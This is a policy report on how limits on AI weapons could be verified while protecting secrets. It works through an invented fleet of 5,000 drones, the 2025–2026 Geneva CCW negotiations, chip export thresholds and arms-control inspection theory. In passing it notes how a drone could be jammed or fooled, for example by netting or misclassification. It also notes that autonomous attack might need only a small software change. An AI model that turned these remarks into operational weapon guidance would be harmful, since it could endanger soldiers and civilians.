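# Verifying limits on AI weapons while protecting research and development secrets

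## AI weapons, proposed limits and the secrets at stake

An AI weapon relies on machine learning to find, choose or attack targets, whether or not a person approves the attack. Engineers train machine-learning software on examples, such as many thousands of labelled pictures of vehicles, instead of writing out every rule by hand. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years. If they agree on a limit, each state will want to know whether the others are keeping it, but much of the evidence is in software that armies, companies and universities have good reasons to hide. No agreement in force today lets inspectors check limits on AI weapons.

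AI weapons and autonomous weapons overlap, but they aren't the same. Some warships carry guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, using radar and fixed rules that engineers wrote decades ago. These guns are autonomous weapons, but they use no machine learning. A drone whose software recognises a tank and then waits for a soldier to press a button is an AI weapon, but it isn't autonomous.

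### One drone, three modes

In this example, an invented state owns 5,000 armed drones of a single type, built by a private company. Each drone runs a vision model, a program that picks out objects in camera images, which the company developed partly at a university. The state has joined an agreement whose central rule is that a person must approve every attack. No real state has signed such an agreement.

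Each drone has a camera, a small onboard computer, a radio link to an operator and an explosive charge. Software can run this hardware in at least three modes. In manual mode, the vision model is off, and the operator watches the video, steers the drone and sets off the attack. In approval mode, the vision model searches the picture, marks a vehicle and sends the image to the operator. If the operator approves, the drone flies itself into the target. In autonomous mode, the drone attacks without waiting for approval once the model's confidence score for the right kind of vehicle is high enough.

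A drone has the same airframe, camera, explosive charge and vision model in approval mode and autonomous mode. The modes differ in the control path, the chain of hardware and software through which an order to fire reaches the weapon. This path starts at the operator's button in approval mode and inside the drone's own computer in autonomous mode. Switching between them could take a change to a single condition in the code. A radio antenna on the hull is weak evidence that an operator must approve each shot, since a drone can have a working link to an operator and still fire without waiting for a message over it.

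Counting and photographing work well enough for missile silos, but they do little to verify limits on AI weapons. According to *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), AI algorithms run invisibly and leave no obvious markers, and no standard set of components reveals the presence of an AI system.

Official definitions of autonomous weapons mostly depend on the operator's role. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, notes that the Pentagon's directive on these weapons classifies weapons mainly by what the operator does in choosing and attacking targets, not by how advanced the technology is. Under that approach, a drone counts as autonomous if it picks its own targets without waiting for permission, whether it is crude or advanced.

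The experts in Geneva have drafted a broader definition. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, to discuss "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. Their December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered any combination of weapons and components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator stepping in. It included such weapons even if a person had set the target parameters beforehand or the weapon could be used only to destroy equipment. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats the capacity to select a target without a person as the core of the definition.

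The experts settled their final wording on 4 September 2026, and the chair read several understandings into the record. According to a machine transcript from the United Nations, the words "is capable of" govern the whole description. A system's intended purpose and primary function don't matter; the group considered proposals based on them but did not adopt them.

The 5,000 drones would seem to fall within the Geneva description if the company has installed an autonomous mode that an operator could switch on, even if the state has never used it. The chair's remarks don't settle whether a drone that would first need a software update also counts. This gap is significant because almost any drone with a camera and a decent processor could become autonomous with an update.

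The chair also distinguished between a commander choosing a specific group of targets before launch, such as a particular enemy formation, and naming only a category, such as tanks. Choosing a specific group can apparently take a weapon outside the description. If the commander only orders a drone to attack tanks, the machine still chooses the targets.

### The limits on offer

The most direct proposal is to ban autonomous attack. The invented state could keep its drones and use them in manual or approval mode, but not in autonomous mode. A stricter version would also require the state to remove that mode. Nearly 100 countries favour negotiating something similar, a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order to fire, according to a Swiss news report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

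Requiring a person to approve each attack is nearly the same as requiring human control, but it demands more of the operator. Suppose an officer clears one drone to destroy any three vehicles on a certain road. One could argue that a human controlled the operation, but nobody approved each attack, so the hypothetical agreement would forbid it.

Most of the diplomatic language is softer than that. The December 2025 draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which lets the required control vary with the context. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Türkiye stated in September that it does not read the experts' wording as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia wants each state to decide what forms the control takes.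 Any of these governments could endorse human control while fielding drones that attack without approval, so the invented agreement is tougher than anything the Geneva experts have agreed on.

Other proposals would allow some autonomy but restrict what a weapon may attack, or where and for how long. Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of campaign groups, wants a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. Under the December 2025 draft, states should confine autonomous weapons to military objects within a defined perimeter, and restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. One of the 5,000 drones might, for example, be limited to armoured vehicles inside an area ten kilometres wide, for half an hour, with one attack per flight. States should also make sure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters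 without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. They should be able to deactivate it in good time, or fit it with a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

States could also limit things an inspector can see, such as the number of armed drones, their weight, their range or the size of the explosive charge. The December 2025 draft has no such limits, perhaps because they don't address what worries most people about autonomous weapons, which is who or what decides to set off the charge. An inspector can check these limits with tools as simple as a set of scales, but how far negotiators should adapt a limit to make it easier to check is a separate problem.

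A state could combine these proposals, for example by accepting a ban on autonomous attacks against people, an approval rule for everything else and a limit of 5,000 drones.

### What verification means

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging information to decide whether a party is keeping an agreement. The inspected party is the state, company or university whose weapons, sites or records inspectors check. Mittelsteadt, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, takes a similar definition of verification from United Nations bodies and warns that the word can cause confusion, because software engineers use it for analysing whether a program behaves as expected.

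The two activities can produce opposite results for the same drone. Suppose the company's specification says that the drone attacks any vehicle the vision model recognises with 95% confidence, and its engineers prove that the program does exactly this. The software has passed verification in the engineer's sense, but the state is in breach of its agreement because nobody approves the attacks. A program that makes drones crash on landing, but never attacks without an operator's approval, fails the engineer's test and complies with the treaty. Military lawyers also use "verification" for an attacker's duty to check that a target is lawful before striking it, whether with a rifle or a drone.

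A state that checks its own compliance isn't doing verification in the arms control sense, or at least not the part that would reassure a rival. Many armed forces have lawyers review new weapons before buying them. These reviews may be thorough and honest, but other governments have only the state's word for it.

Mittelsteadt judges verification by a standard short of perfect certainty, borrowed from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence. Nitze held that good verification should catch any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the cheater the benefit. By that standard, one drone with the wrong setting out of 5,000 may not matter much, but 2,000 would. Mittelsteadt adds that a method that falls short of this standard can still help if it leaves a would-be cheater unsure of escaping discovery.

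Besides the lack of visible markers, AI makes the standard harder to meet because training produces software that even skilled engineers struggle to read. Inspectors with the drone's complete code would not necessarily know what the drone will do. They are also unlikely to get the code. Mittelsteadt writes that competition in AI gives states and companies a strong reason to guard their algorithms, and even to avoid admitting which of their systems use AI.

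### What an inspection could give away

The secrets in the example belong to three different owners, and a leak would hurt different people in each case.

The state's secrets are the design of the drone and, above all, its weaknesses. An inspector who learns which radio frequencies the drone uses has learned how to jam it, and one who learns that its vision model misclassifies a tank under netting as a farm building has learned how to hide a tank. Such a leak endangers the soldiers who count on the drones in a war and the civilians those soldiers defend. It may also endanger civilians near the fighting, if an enemy discovers how to make the drone identify a bus as an armoured vehicle. The design can also spread beyond the inspecting state to an armed group that would never sign any agreement.

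A state that owns a single type of drone can't easily fix a weakness in its radio, even with money. It can replace the radio in 5,000 drones, but that is expensive and takes years, and the whole fleet shares the weakness until the work is finished.

The company's trade secrets include its source code, the trained model, its training data, its manufacturing methods and perhaps the names and prices of its suppliers. A leak would most obviously benefit a rival firm in the inspector's home country, which could skip years of paid work. The company would lose sales, its investors would lose money, and some of its employees might lose their jobs. If the company also sells the same vision software for farming or bridge inspection, it could lose those customers too. Unlike a soldier, a company can in principle get compensation, though it would first have to prove who leaked what.

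Keeping a new training method secret might matter a great deal to the university's researchers in the months before they publish it and hardly at all afterwards. If the method leaks early, another group can publish it first, and the university can lose the chance to patent it. The greatest loss probably falls on the doctoral student whose thesis depends on the result. That student had no part in deciding to join an arms control agreement and may not have known that the model would be used in a weapon. Any people identifiable in the training images also have an interest in confidentiality.

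One file can hold all three kinds of secret. The trained vision model is the company's property and embodies the university's unreleased method. Anyone who holds a copy can also test it against millions of pictures until they find what it fails to recognise, which makes its theft a military problem as well as a commercial one. The company can't let inspectors copy the file just by waiving its own rights, because the state and the university have something to lose too.

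The December 2025 draft encourages states to exchange their practices on legal reviews of weapons, but only voluntarily, and with allowance for national security and for commercial restrictions on proprietary information. These conditions apply even though methods of legal review are far less sensitive than the weapons. In September 2026 Türkiye went further, declaring that nothing in the experts' final report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities, or require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A verification scheme that depended on inspectors reading the source code would conflict with that position. Giving inspectors more access can make their findings more certain, but it also lets them learn more secrets.

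### Where the negotiations stand

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states and takes decisions by consensus, so a single government can block nearly any proposal. Its expert group spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 drawing up elements for an "instrument", a term chosen to cover both treaties and non-binding texts. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026 and passed the matter to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva that November.

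Treaty supporters had a fairly concrete plan. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, leading to a draft protocol. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a protocol is an additional treaty that binds the states that accept it. Seven countries had asked for a faster schedule, with a draft in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject, although such a vote commits a government to much less than a treaty would.

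The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that states gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. States are to decide after the drafting whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a text on the screen at around two in the morning called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a Geneva funder that criticises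 the states resisting negotiations, and the meeting took place behind closed doors, so the hour-by-hour detail deserves some caution, though the outcome is not in dispute.

The United States and Russia led the opposition to a treaty mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The Russian delegation had told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and considerable advantages in the weapons. Lex International also counts India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations, according to an AFP report, Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Türkiye has said that the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. China and the United Kingdom welcomed the September report and wanted a further mandate within the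 convention, but neither called for a treaty at the preparatory meeting.

On the other side, Jurist names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the bloc that led the push for a binding protocol. The figure most often cited for their cause, 98 states, comes from campaigners. The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters, but Jurist describes the same tally as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

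The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots described the outcome as the lowest common denominator. The campaigners' view seems more accurate, at least for anyone hoping for binding limits soon. The expert group has permission to draft, but the states that blocked a treaty mandate in November can block a binding protocol in 2028 under the same consensus rule.

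The December 2025 draft under discussion contains essentially no verification measures. The closest it comes is that it would require each state to conduct its own legal reviews, test and evaluate its weapons, train operators, and have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that may have broken the laws of war. It does not provide for inspections, declarations of how many weapons a state holds, exchanges of technical data, or an international body to judge compliance.

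The September 2026 report replaced that draft, and there is little sign that it added anything on verification. Its chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, went through its contents at the preparatory meeting (machine transcript, United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). He listed the description of the weapons, the laws of war, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility, but not verification. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute.

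The Geneva documents describe autonomous weapons and include some language about human control, but they don't require the state with 5,000 drones to have a person approve every attack. They also give other governments no way to check whether it does. The mandate for 2027 and 2028, as Løvold quotes it, neither requires nor forbids the experts to draft inspection rules.

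## Choosing a limit and deciding whom it covers

If the Geneva experts do draft inspection rules, they will first need to choose a limit that inspectors can check, and then decide whose work it covers. A badly chosen limit could send inspectors into university laboratories that have never worked on a weapon, most of which a better limit could exempt.

### Early limits and late limits

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) gives examples of how states have limited weapons at nearly every stage of a weapon's life. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty applies early, by restricting access to the underlying technology. The bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions forbid states to develop, make or stockpile the weapons, but don't restrict the technology behind them. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed both sides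 to build missiles but capped the number. Other agreements restrict only how armies may use a weapon in war.

The entries below show how limits at each stage might work for the invented state with 5,000 drones. They are inferred from that example because nobody has tried these limits on AI weapons.

| Limit on | Evidence of a violation | When it would appear | Who would have to open their doors |
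|---|---|---|---|
| Research into machine targeting | Grant applications, notebooks, unpublished code | Years before a weapon exists, if the purpose is clear by then | University vision laboratories, including many with no military work |
| Development of an autonomous mode | Contract requirements, design documents, code, labelled military images | Months or years ahead for a new drone, perhaps days for a new mode | The company's engineers and any university group working with them |
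| Testing without an operator's approval | Flights at a range, radio and software logs | Before production of a new weapon; simulated tests leave few outside traces | Test ranges and the company's simulation team |
| Production | Factory counts, orders for parts, software loaded at the factory | As drones leave the assembly line | The factory, and rarely a laboratory |
| Deployment | Drones in depots, installed software, training manuals | Once the armed forces have the weapon | Military bases, and the company if inspectors can't interpret the software |
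| Use | Wreckage, video, messages between drone and operator | After an attack | The unit involved, and the company if the logs need explaining |

Limits on the later stages seem to burden researchers much less. An inspector counting drones in a warehouse has no reason to visit a university. Such limits also have some precedent. European powers signed treaties between 1868 and 1936 on poison gas, submarines, aircraft and exploding bullets, and Lamberth and Scharre note that none of these treaties tried to stop the spread of the science behind the weapons, such as chemistry or the internal combustion engine.

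Late limits spare research well when they cover things inspectors can count, but less well under the approval rule, because a legal drone and an illegal one differ only in their software. An inspector who finds a program on a drone at an air base has to learn what it does, and the people who know work for the company or perhaps the university. A limit on deployment can therefore still lead inspectors to a laboratory. But their questions would be narrower, covering what the laboratory delivered for that drone and not unrelated research nearby, such as work on crop diseases.

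The standard reply is that limits applied late in a weapon's life reveal cheating too late. A rule on use alone can hardly meet Nitze's standard of timely warning, since the first evidence of a violation may be a burnt-out bus. A limit on deployment works better for weapons that take years to build, but the invented state already has its drones. It could keep them in approval mode for a decade and send out new software the night before a war.

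An earlier limit wouldn't necessarily give more warning. Autonomous mode needs the same vision model that the state already uses legally in approval mode. The research is finished, and it broke no rules. The company would only need to make a small change to the code, which it could test in a simulator. Inspectors could therefore search every vision laboratory in the country and find nothing. The complaint about lateness is a good reason not to rely on a limit on use alone, but it does little to justify inspecting research for drones like these.

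Early limits make more sense for weapons that don't exist yet. If the state wanted 500 drones that divide up targets among themselves without an operator, it would probably need new methods, years of work and large test flights that satellites could photograph. Lamberth and Scharre add that states may find it easier to give up weapons that their forces don't yet depend on. They count the limits on blinding lasers, biological weapons and nuclear weapons on the seabed among the successful pre-emptive ones.

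Limits are hard to write because negotiators have to guess how the technology will develop. Before the First World War, states banned the use of projectiles to spread poison gas. Germany released its chlorine at Ypres from canisters, which the wording technically allowed. Similarly, a ban on swarms of 100 or more drones would give states a reason to build swarms of 99.

### What inspectors would measure

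Lamberth and Scharre's most direct option is intrusive inspection, in which outsiders get access to facilities and weapons to check that the software follows the rules. Besides the risk to secrets, they worry that the state can change the software after the inspectors leave, since installing an update takes far less time than building another missile. Devices that monitor the software continuously might help, as might hardware that makes the forbidden behaviour impossible, but Lamberth and Scharre consider inspection a weak option until somebody solves the update problem. They also warn that an innocent update on the eve of a conflict could set off an alarm and convince other states that the agreement had collapsed.

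States could agree to limit a weapon's size, weight, endurance or payload instead of its software. If governments fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, because a limit on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify. Physical limits would protect companies' secrets almost completely, because inspectors would never need to see the software.

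It would also require the invented state to give up all 5,000 drones, including any that a soldier steers by hand. States resist limits on weapons they find valuable in battle, and since the war in Ukraine few armies doubt the value of drones. A cap on numbers is easier to accept, and it limits the damage a successful cheat could do. An approval rule combined with a cap of 5,000 seems better than either alone.

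Rules could also apply to behaviour that other states can see. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how autonomous warships should act near other vessels, whatever algorithm steers them. This approach could work at sea in peacetime, but it does little to help verify the approval rule, because a drone diving at a tank looks the same whether or not an operator has approved the strike.

The remaining option is to limit computing hardware. Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and a few countries control key steps in making those chips. Even imperfect controls could work, because a cheater would have to collect so many chips. Monitoring large computing clusters may therefore be a sensible way to check who is training such models. Hardware limits would be harder to enforce on drones, because using a trained model generally takes much less computing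 than training it, and a single smuggled chip is enough for one drone.

### Why chip thresholds suit small weapons badly

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the mismatch with the V-Bat, an aircraft made by the American company Shield AI that can fly in autonomous swarms. Shield AI listed an onboard computer with a speed of 100 TOPS (trillions of arithmetic operations per second), which matches the Jetson Orin NX, a small module that the chip company NVIDIA sells for robots. The paper gives the threshold above which the United States restricts exports of AI chips as 4,800 TOPS, which is 48 times the module's speed.

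The comparison mixes two units. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets the 4,800 threshold in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's TOPS by the number of bits in each operation. If the module's 100 TOPS are 8-bit operations, as is usual for this sort of product, it scores 800. If the advertised speed also assumes that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, it is double the speed that the export measure counts, and the module scores 400. The threshold was therefore six or twelve times the module's score, so Simmons-Edler and colleagues were still right that the drone's computer fell well below it.

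Both sides of the comparison have changed since then. NVIDIA now sells a robot module, the Jetson T5000, which it advertises at 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations per second with the shortcut included. Without the shortcut, the speed is 1,035 trillion, which gives a total processing performance of about 4,140. NVIDIA describes a smaller module, the T4000, as a version for tighter limits on power and heat.

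The threshold of 4,800 still applied in early 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*. In January 2026 the United States relaxed its rules for some chips above that threshold. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that officials had previously presumed they would refuse licences for China and Macau, but would now judge certain chips below 21,000 case by case. The chips must also stay under a limit on memory speed. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* names NVIDIA's H200, a data-centre chip, as one that qualifies.

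| Module or limit | Advertised speed (trillion operations per second) | Total processing performance |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin NX | 100 | 400 to 800 |
| Jetson T4000 | 1,200 | about 2,400 |
| Jetson T5000 | 2,070 | about 4,140 |
| US export threshold | | 4,800 |
| Ceiling for case-by-case review, January 2026 | | 21,000 |

Although the best robot module has nearly reached the export threshold, a hardware limit set there would not stop autonomous drones, because they don't need the best module. NVIDIA promotes the T5000 for humanoid robots, and it can draw 130 watts. The Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its targets, tracks them with a much older NVIDIA module, the Jetson TX2. To stop autonomous drones, the limit would have to be below the performance of the weakest computer that can guide one.

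The 2023 rule has a separate, more lightly controlled entry that begins at 8 TOPS. A treaty limit set there would cover the V-Bat's computer, but also an enormous number of phones, laptops and cars. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also expected Chinese firms to produce an equivalent of the Orin NX before long, so foreign export controls might fail anyway. An inspector may still learn something from the chips inside a weapon, but can't use their speed to tell an armed drone from a delivery robot.

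### Which systems count as AI-powered weapons

If hardware can't define the weapons, perhaps their function can. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, propose extra oversight for any military system that meets both of these criteria:

- The system needs machine learning to function, and this brings risks particular to AI, such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably or performing worse in unfamiliar surroundings.
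- At least one capability that depends on machine learning contributes to decisions about lethal force, or to advice on it, with some degree of autonomy and with or without human oversight.

A warship's gun that follows fixed rules fails the first criterion, and software that predicts when a tank engine will need repair fails the second. The invented state's drones meet both criteria in approval mode and autonomous mode, because the vision model proposes the target in each. Manual mode is less clear, since the drone carries the vision model but doesn't use it. Meeting both criteria means that somebody has to examine the weapon more closely, not that it is illegal. The approval rule would then determine what the state may do with it.

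The word "advice" extends the definition well beyond drones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' examples include several command systems, among them Palantir's AI Platform and Defense Llama, a language model that Scale AI offers for military planning. Including them is reasonable because people who are short of time often defer to a machine's recommendation, so the officer who formally makes the decision may be doing little more than agreeing. The 2024 paper similarly argued that the phrase "human in the loop" increasingly describes a person who presses a button without much idea of what the system is doing or why.

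Suppose an officer in the invented state pastes reports from six drones into an ordinary commercial chatbot, asks which vehicle to attack first, and gets an answer. The chatbot has then advised on lethal force, though its supplier may not know this and most of its customers probably use it for nonmilitary tasks. The two criteria apply to systems, not suppliers. But to understand the advice, inspectors would need to know which version of the model the officer used and whether anyone had given it extra military training, and some of those records belong to the supplier. On a broad reading, a rule that began with armed drones could cover every firm that sells a capable general-purpose model.

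No arms control agreement went that far in 2026. A model that only gives advice attacks nothing itself, so it would seem to fall outside the Geneva experts' description. The United States came closer to regulating suppliers directly, but it did so through export controls. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued controls on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of certain advanced models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the controls applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but exempted any model whose weights were already widely available and any closed model less powerful than the best of those. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as defunct.

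A workable compromise would cover whoever adapts a general-purpose model for targeting, and exempt the original supplier unless it adapts the model itself or knowingly sells it for targeting. This would exempt most suppliers. But the strongest general-purpose models may give useful targeting advice without adaptation, and then the most important part of the system would belong to a company with no obligations.

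### Whom the rules cover

The same problem arises in deciding which laboratories must declare their work, and each of the obvious tests has a different flaw.

A purpose test limits work according to what it is for. The protocol on blinding lasers, for example, bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness but sets no limit on laser power. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections, treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Checking the quantity helps because people can lie about their intentions. Inspectors would have reason to question a school that held 100 tonnes of nerve agent ingredients, whatever purpose it claimed.

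Software has no physical measure, like a warship's tonnage, on which to base a limit. The same model file could recognise vehicles for a traffic survey or for a drone. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the city government of Tianjin, in China, promotes dozens of underwater drones as suitable for both civilian and military work. Inspectors could instead look for outward signs of purpose. US chip controls already do this in part: CSET, the Georgetown centre where Mittelsteadt published his study, assesses chips by total performance, performance density and what the maker designed or marketed them for. For a vision model, the equivalent evidence would be sales brochures and contract specifications.

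Thresholds spare small operators from paperwork. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant must declare certain industrial chemicals if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year, while a laboratory may make up to 100 grams a year of the most dangerous chemicals for research or medicine without declaring it. A threshold based on the amount of computation used in training would miss the drones. If the company trains its vision model on a million pictures, shows it each picture 100 times, and needs 300 billion operations each time, training takes 3 × 10^19 operations, about one three-millionth of the 10^26 in the American rule. A better threshold would be the number of armed drones a company equips or the number of military images it holds.

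Any threshold also needs regular checks. One company complained to the Bureau of Industry and Security that a customer whose computer was under the limit at the time of sale could quietly upgrade it later. The bureau replied that it didn't expect exporters to get a signed statement from every computer user in China, but that they should consider the information that reaches them in the normal course of business. An arms control body would have to be stricter, and would probably want a new declaration every year.

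Military funding is much easier to trace because governments keep accounts, but it is a crude test. Defence ministries pay for mathematics and medical research unrelated to weapons, and a company can develop an autonomous mode with its own money and sell it later. Simmons-Edler and colleagues nevertheless want universities and companies to disclose military funding and to keep civilian and military staff, models and infrastructure apart. In 2024 they also predicted that government money for academic AI would increasingly go to topics with military uses, in which case a funding test would cover more university research every year.

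Weapons integration is probably the best basis for coverage. The rules would apply to anyone who puts software into a weapon or adapts it to work in one. Integration takes real engineering, though the skills are common, and it leaves contracts, test reports and delivery records. Military data could serve as a second test. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that the quality of military datasets will limit autonomous weapons more than access to algorithms will, since anyone can download most algorithms. They recommend regulating explicit weapons research and military datasets, but not basic AI research.

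Declaring a laboratory could expose it to attack. Under the laws of war, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry about what this means for universities, data centres and even individual researchers. An enemy could use a declaration that lists the laboratories behind a weapon as a target list, which is another reason to keep the declaration short and confidential.

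### Open research and hiding places

The usual way to protect basic research is to exempt it. US export law, for instance, generally excludes research that scientists intend to publish, as long as they haven't accepted secrecy restrictions. Inspectors can partly check compliance with such an exemption by reading the published papers. The exemption works less well for the university's new training method, which stays secret until publication, so negotiators would have to accept a promise to publish and set a deadline. Publishing a method also shouldn't exempt a weapon that uses it.

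Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that if AI becomes central to national defence, governments will instead treat AI researchers as they once treated nuclear scientists, whose travel they restricted and whose papers they sometimes blocked. The United States has already refused visas to some Chinese researchers. Such measures can backfire. The United States expelled the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen early in the Cold War, and he went on to found China's rocket programme.

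The evidence for this fear is uneven. The visa refusals and chip controls are real, but broad restrictions on publishing AI research are mostly a forecast, and the American controls on model weights, which looked like a step in that direction, didn't last. States adopted these measures to stay ahead of their rivals, not because of an arms control agreement, and an agreement that people trusted might reduce the pressure to do so. But a government that expects foreign inspectors in a laboratory could respond by classifying the work and sending the foreign students home. Wider coverage would expose more laboratories to that risk.

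People who worry about cheating have the opposite concern, that if basic research is exempt, a state can move its weapons work to a campus and call it basic research. By 2021, an estimated 48 Chinese universities and 45 companies were involved in research and development on underwater drones, some of it military, and the United States has blacklisted several leading Chinese universities for contributing to AI weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want to protect academic research, but they expect universities in many other countries to get drawn into weapons work too. Their own evidence makes a blanket exemption for universities hard to defend.

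An exemption could instead apply to particular kinds of work at any institution, and only to routine declarations. A published study of image recognition, for example, would not have to be declared. Another state with specific grounds for suspicion could still request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to investigate a suspected violation. Some violations could remain hidden because other states might have no grounds to suspect them. But autonomous drones must eventually leave the campus, and the company, the test range and the depots would all remain open to inspection.

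### The company and the university

Suppose the invented state's defence ministry paid for the company's drone work and for part of the university's project. On campus, a research group developed a new training method and tried it on public photographs of traffic. A doctoral student then spent six months at the company, using the method and 200,000 military images to train the drone's vision model. The company also sells a version of its software to farmers.

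A threshold of 10^26 training operations would cover none of the three groups. A funding test would cover the drone team and everyone on the university project, including a researcher who only labelled pictures of buses. A purpose test would cover the drone team and exclude the farming business, but there would probably be a dispute over what the university group's grant application meant by "robust vehicle recognition".

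Tests based on integration and military data give more sensible results. They cover the drone team and the student's six months at the company. They don't cover the farming business, as long as it has its own staff and doesn't use the military images. The university would declare the ministry's grant, but the grant alone wouldn't be grounds for inspecting the campus. The group could keep its training method confidential until publication or the deadline. But if the student brought the 200,000 military images back to the university to improve the model, the laboratory would be doing weapons work and would have to declare it.

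## What inspectors need to see and what can be withheld

Once negotiators have settled that the agreement covers the drone team and the student's six months at the company, they have to decide what inspectors may ask for. If the company handed over everything, other governments would have good grounds for judging whether the drones wait for approval, but they would also know how to defeat the drones.

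### Assurance and exposure

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the conflict between showing inspectors enough to verify compliance and protecting military secrets. A state could remove the other side's fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for the rarity of arms control, by allowing inspections. States seldom do, because inspectors learn other things too. For example, inspectors confirming that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

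Monitoring under a deal must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating isn't worthwhile, but it must not give the monitoring state too large a military advantage. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

Coe and Vaynman put this into a bargaining model in which one state might arm and another watches. A state that keeps the deal gets better terms, which it loses if it is caught arming. In any one round, the chance of losing them is λ + τ(1 − λ), where λ is the chance that a secret arms effort succeeds in that round and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. If λ is 10% and spies and satellites alone give a τ of 20%, a cheating state has a 28% chance of losing the better terms. If inspectors raise τ to 80%, that chance rises to 82%. But opening up to inspectors can also improve the watching state's prospects in a war, and if they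 improve enough, that state does better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned.

The formula counts every success as a discovery, on the assumption that everyone notices at once when an arms effort succeeds. That is reasonable for a new fleet of bombers, but the invented state could install an autonomous mode on its 5,000 drones and tell nobody until it used them. Inspectors would then have to find the change themselves, so τ matters even more for software than the model implies.

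The historical evidence comes from three cases, which together cover almost 40% of all global arming in the past two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the arming the trade-off caused. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it had no weapons programmes to hide, because it expected the United States to use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to keep track of Germany, while Britain resisted them for fear of revealing its own weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

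The drones present the same problem on a small scale. An inspector who watches a test flight to check that a drone waits for approval could also record its radio frequency and how it behaves when the link drops.

### Where AI weapons fall

Some weapons make this trade-off much worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions are developed in the same way, whether they are deployed in the same way, and how fast one can be converted into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends on its range of uses and the cost of each additional unit. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability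 is low, and they learn more about other things in the process when integration is high.

Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapon technologies into 29 episodes, because some technologies changed category over time.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
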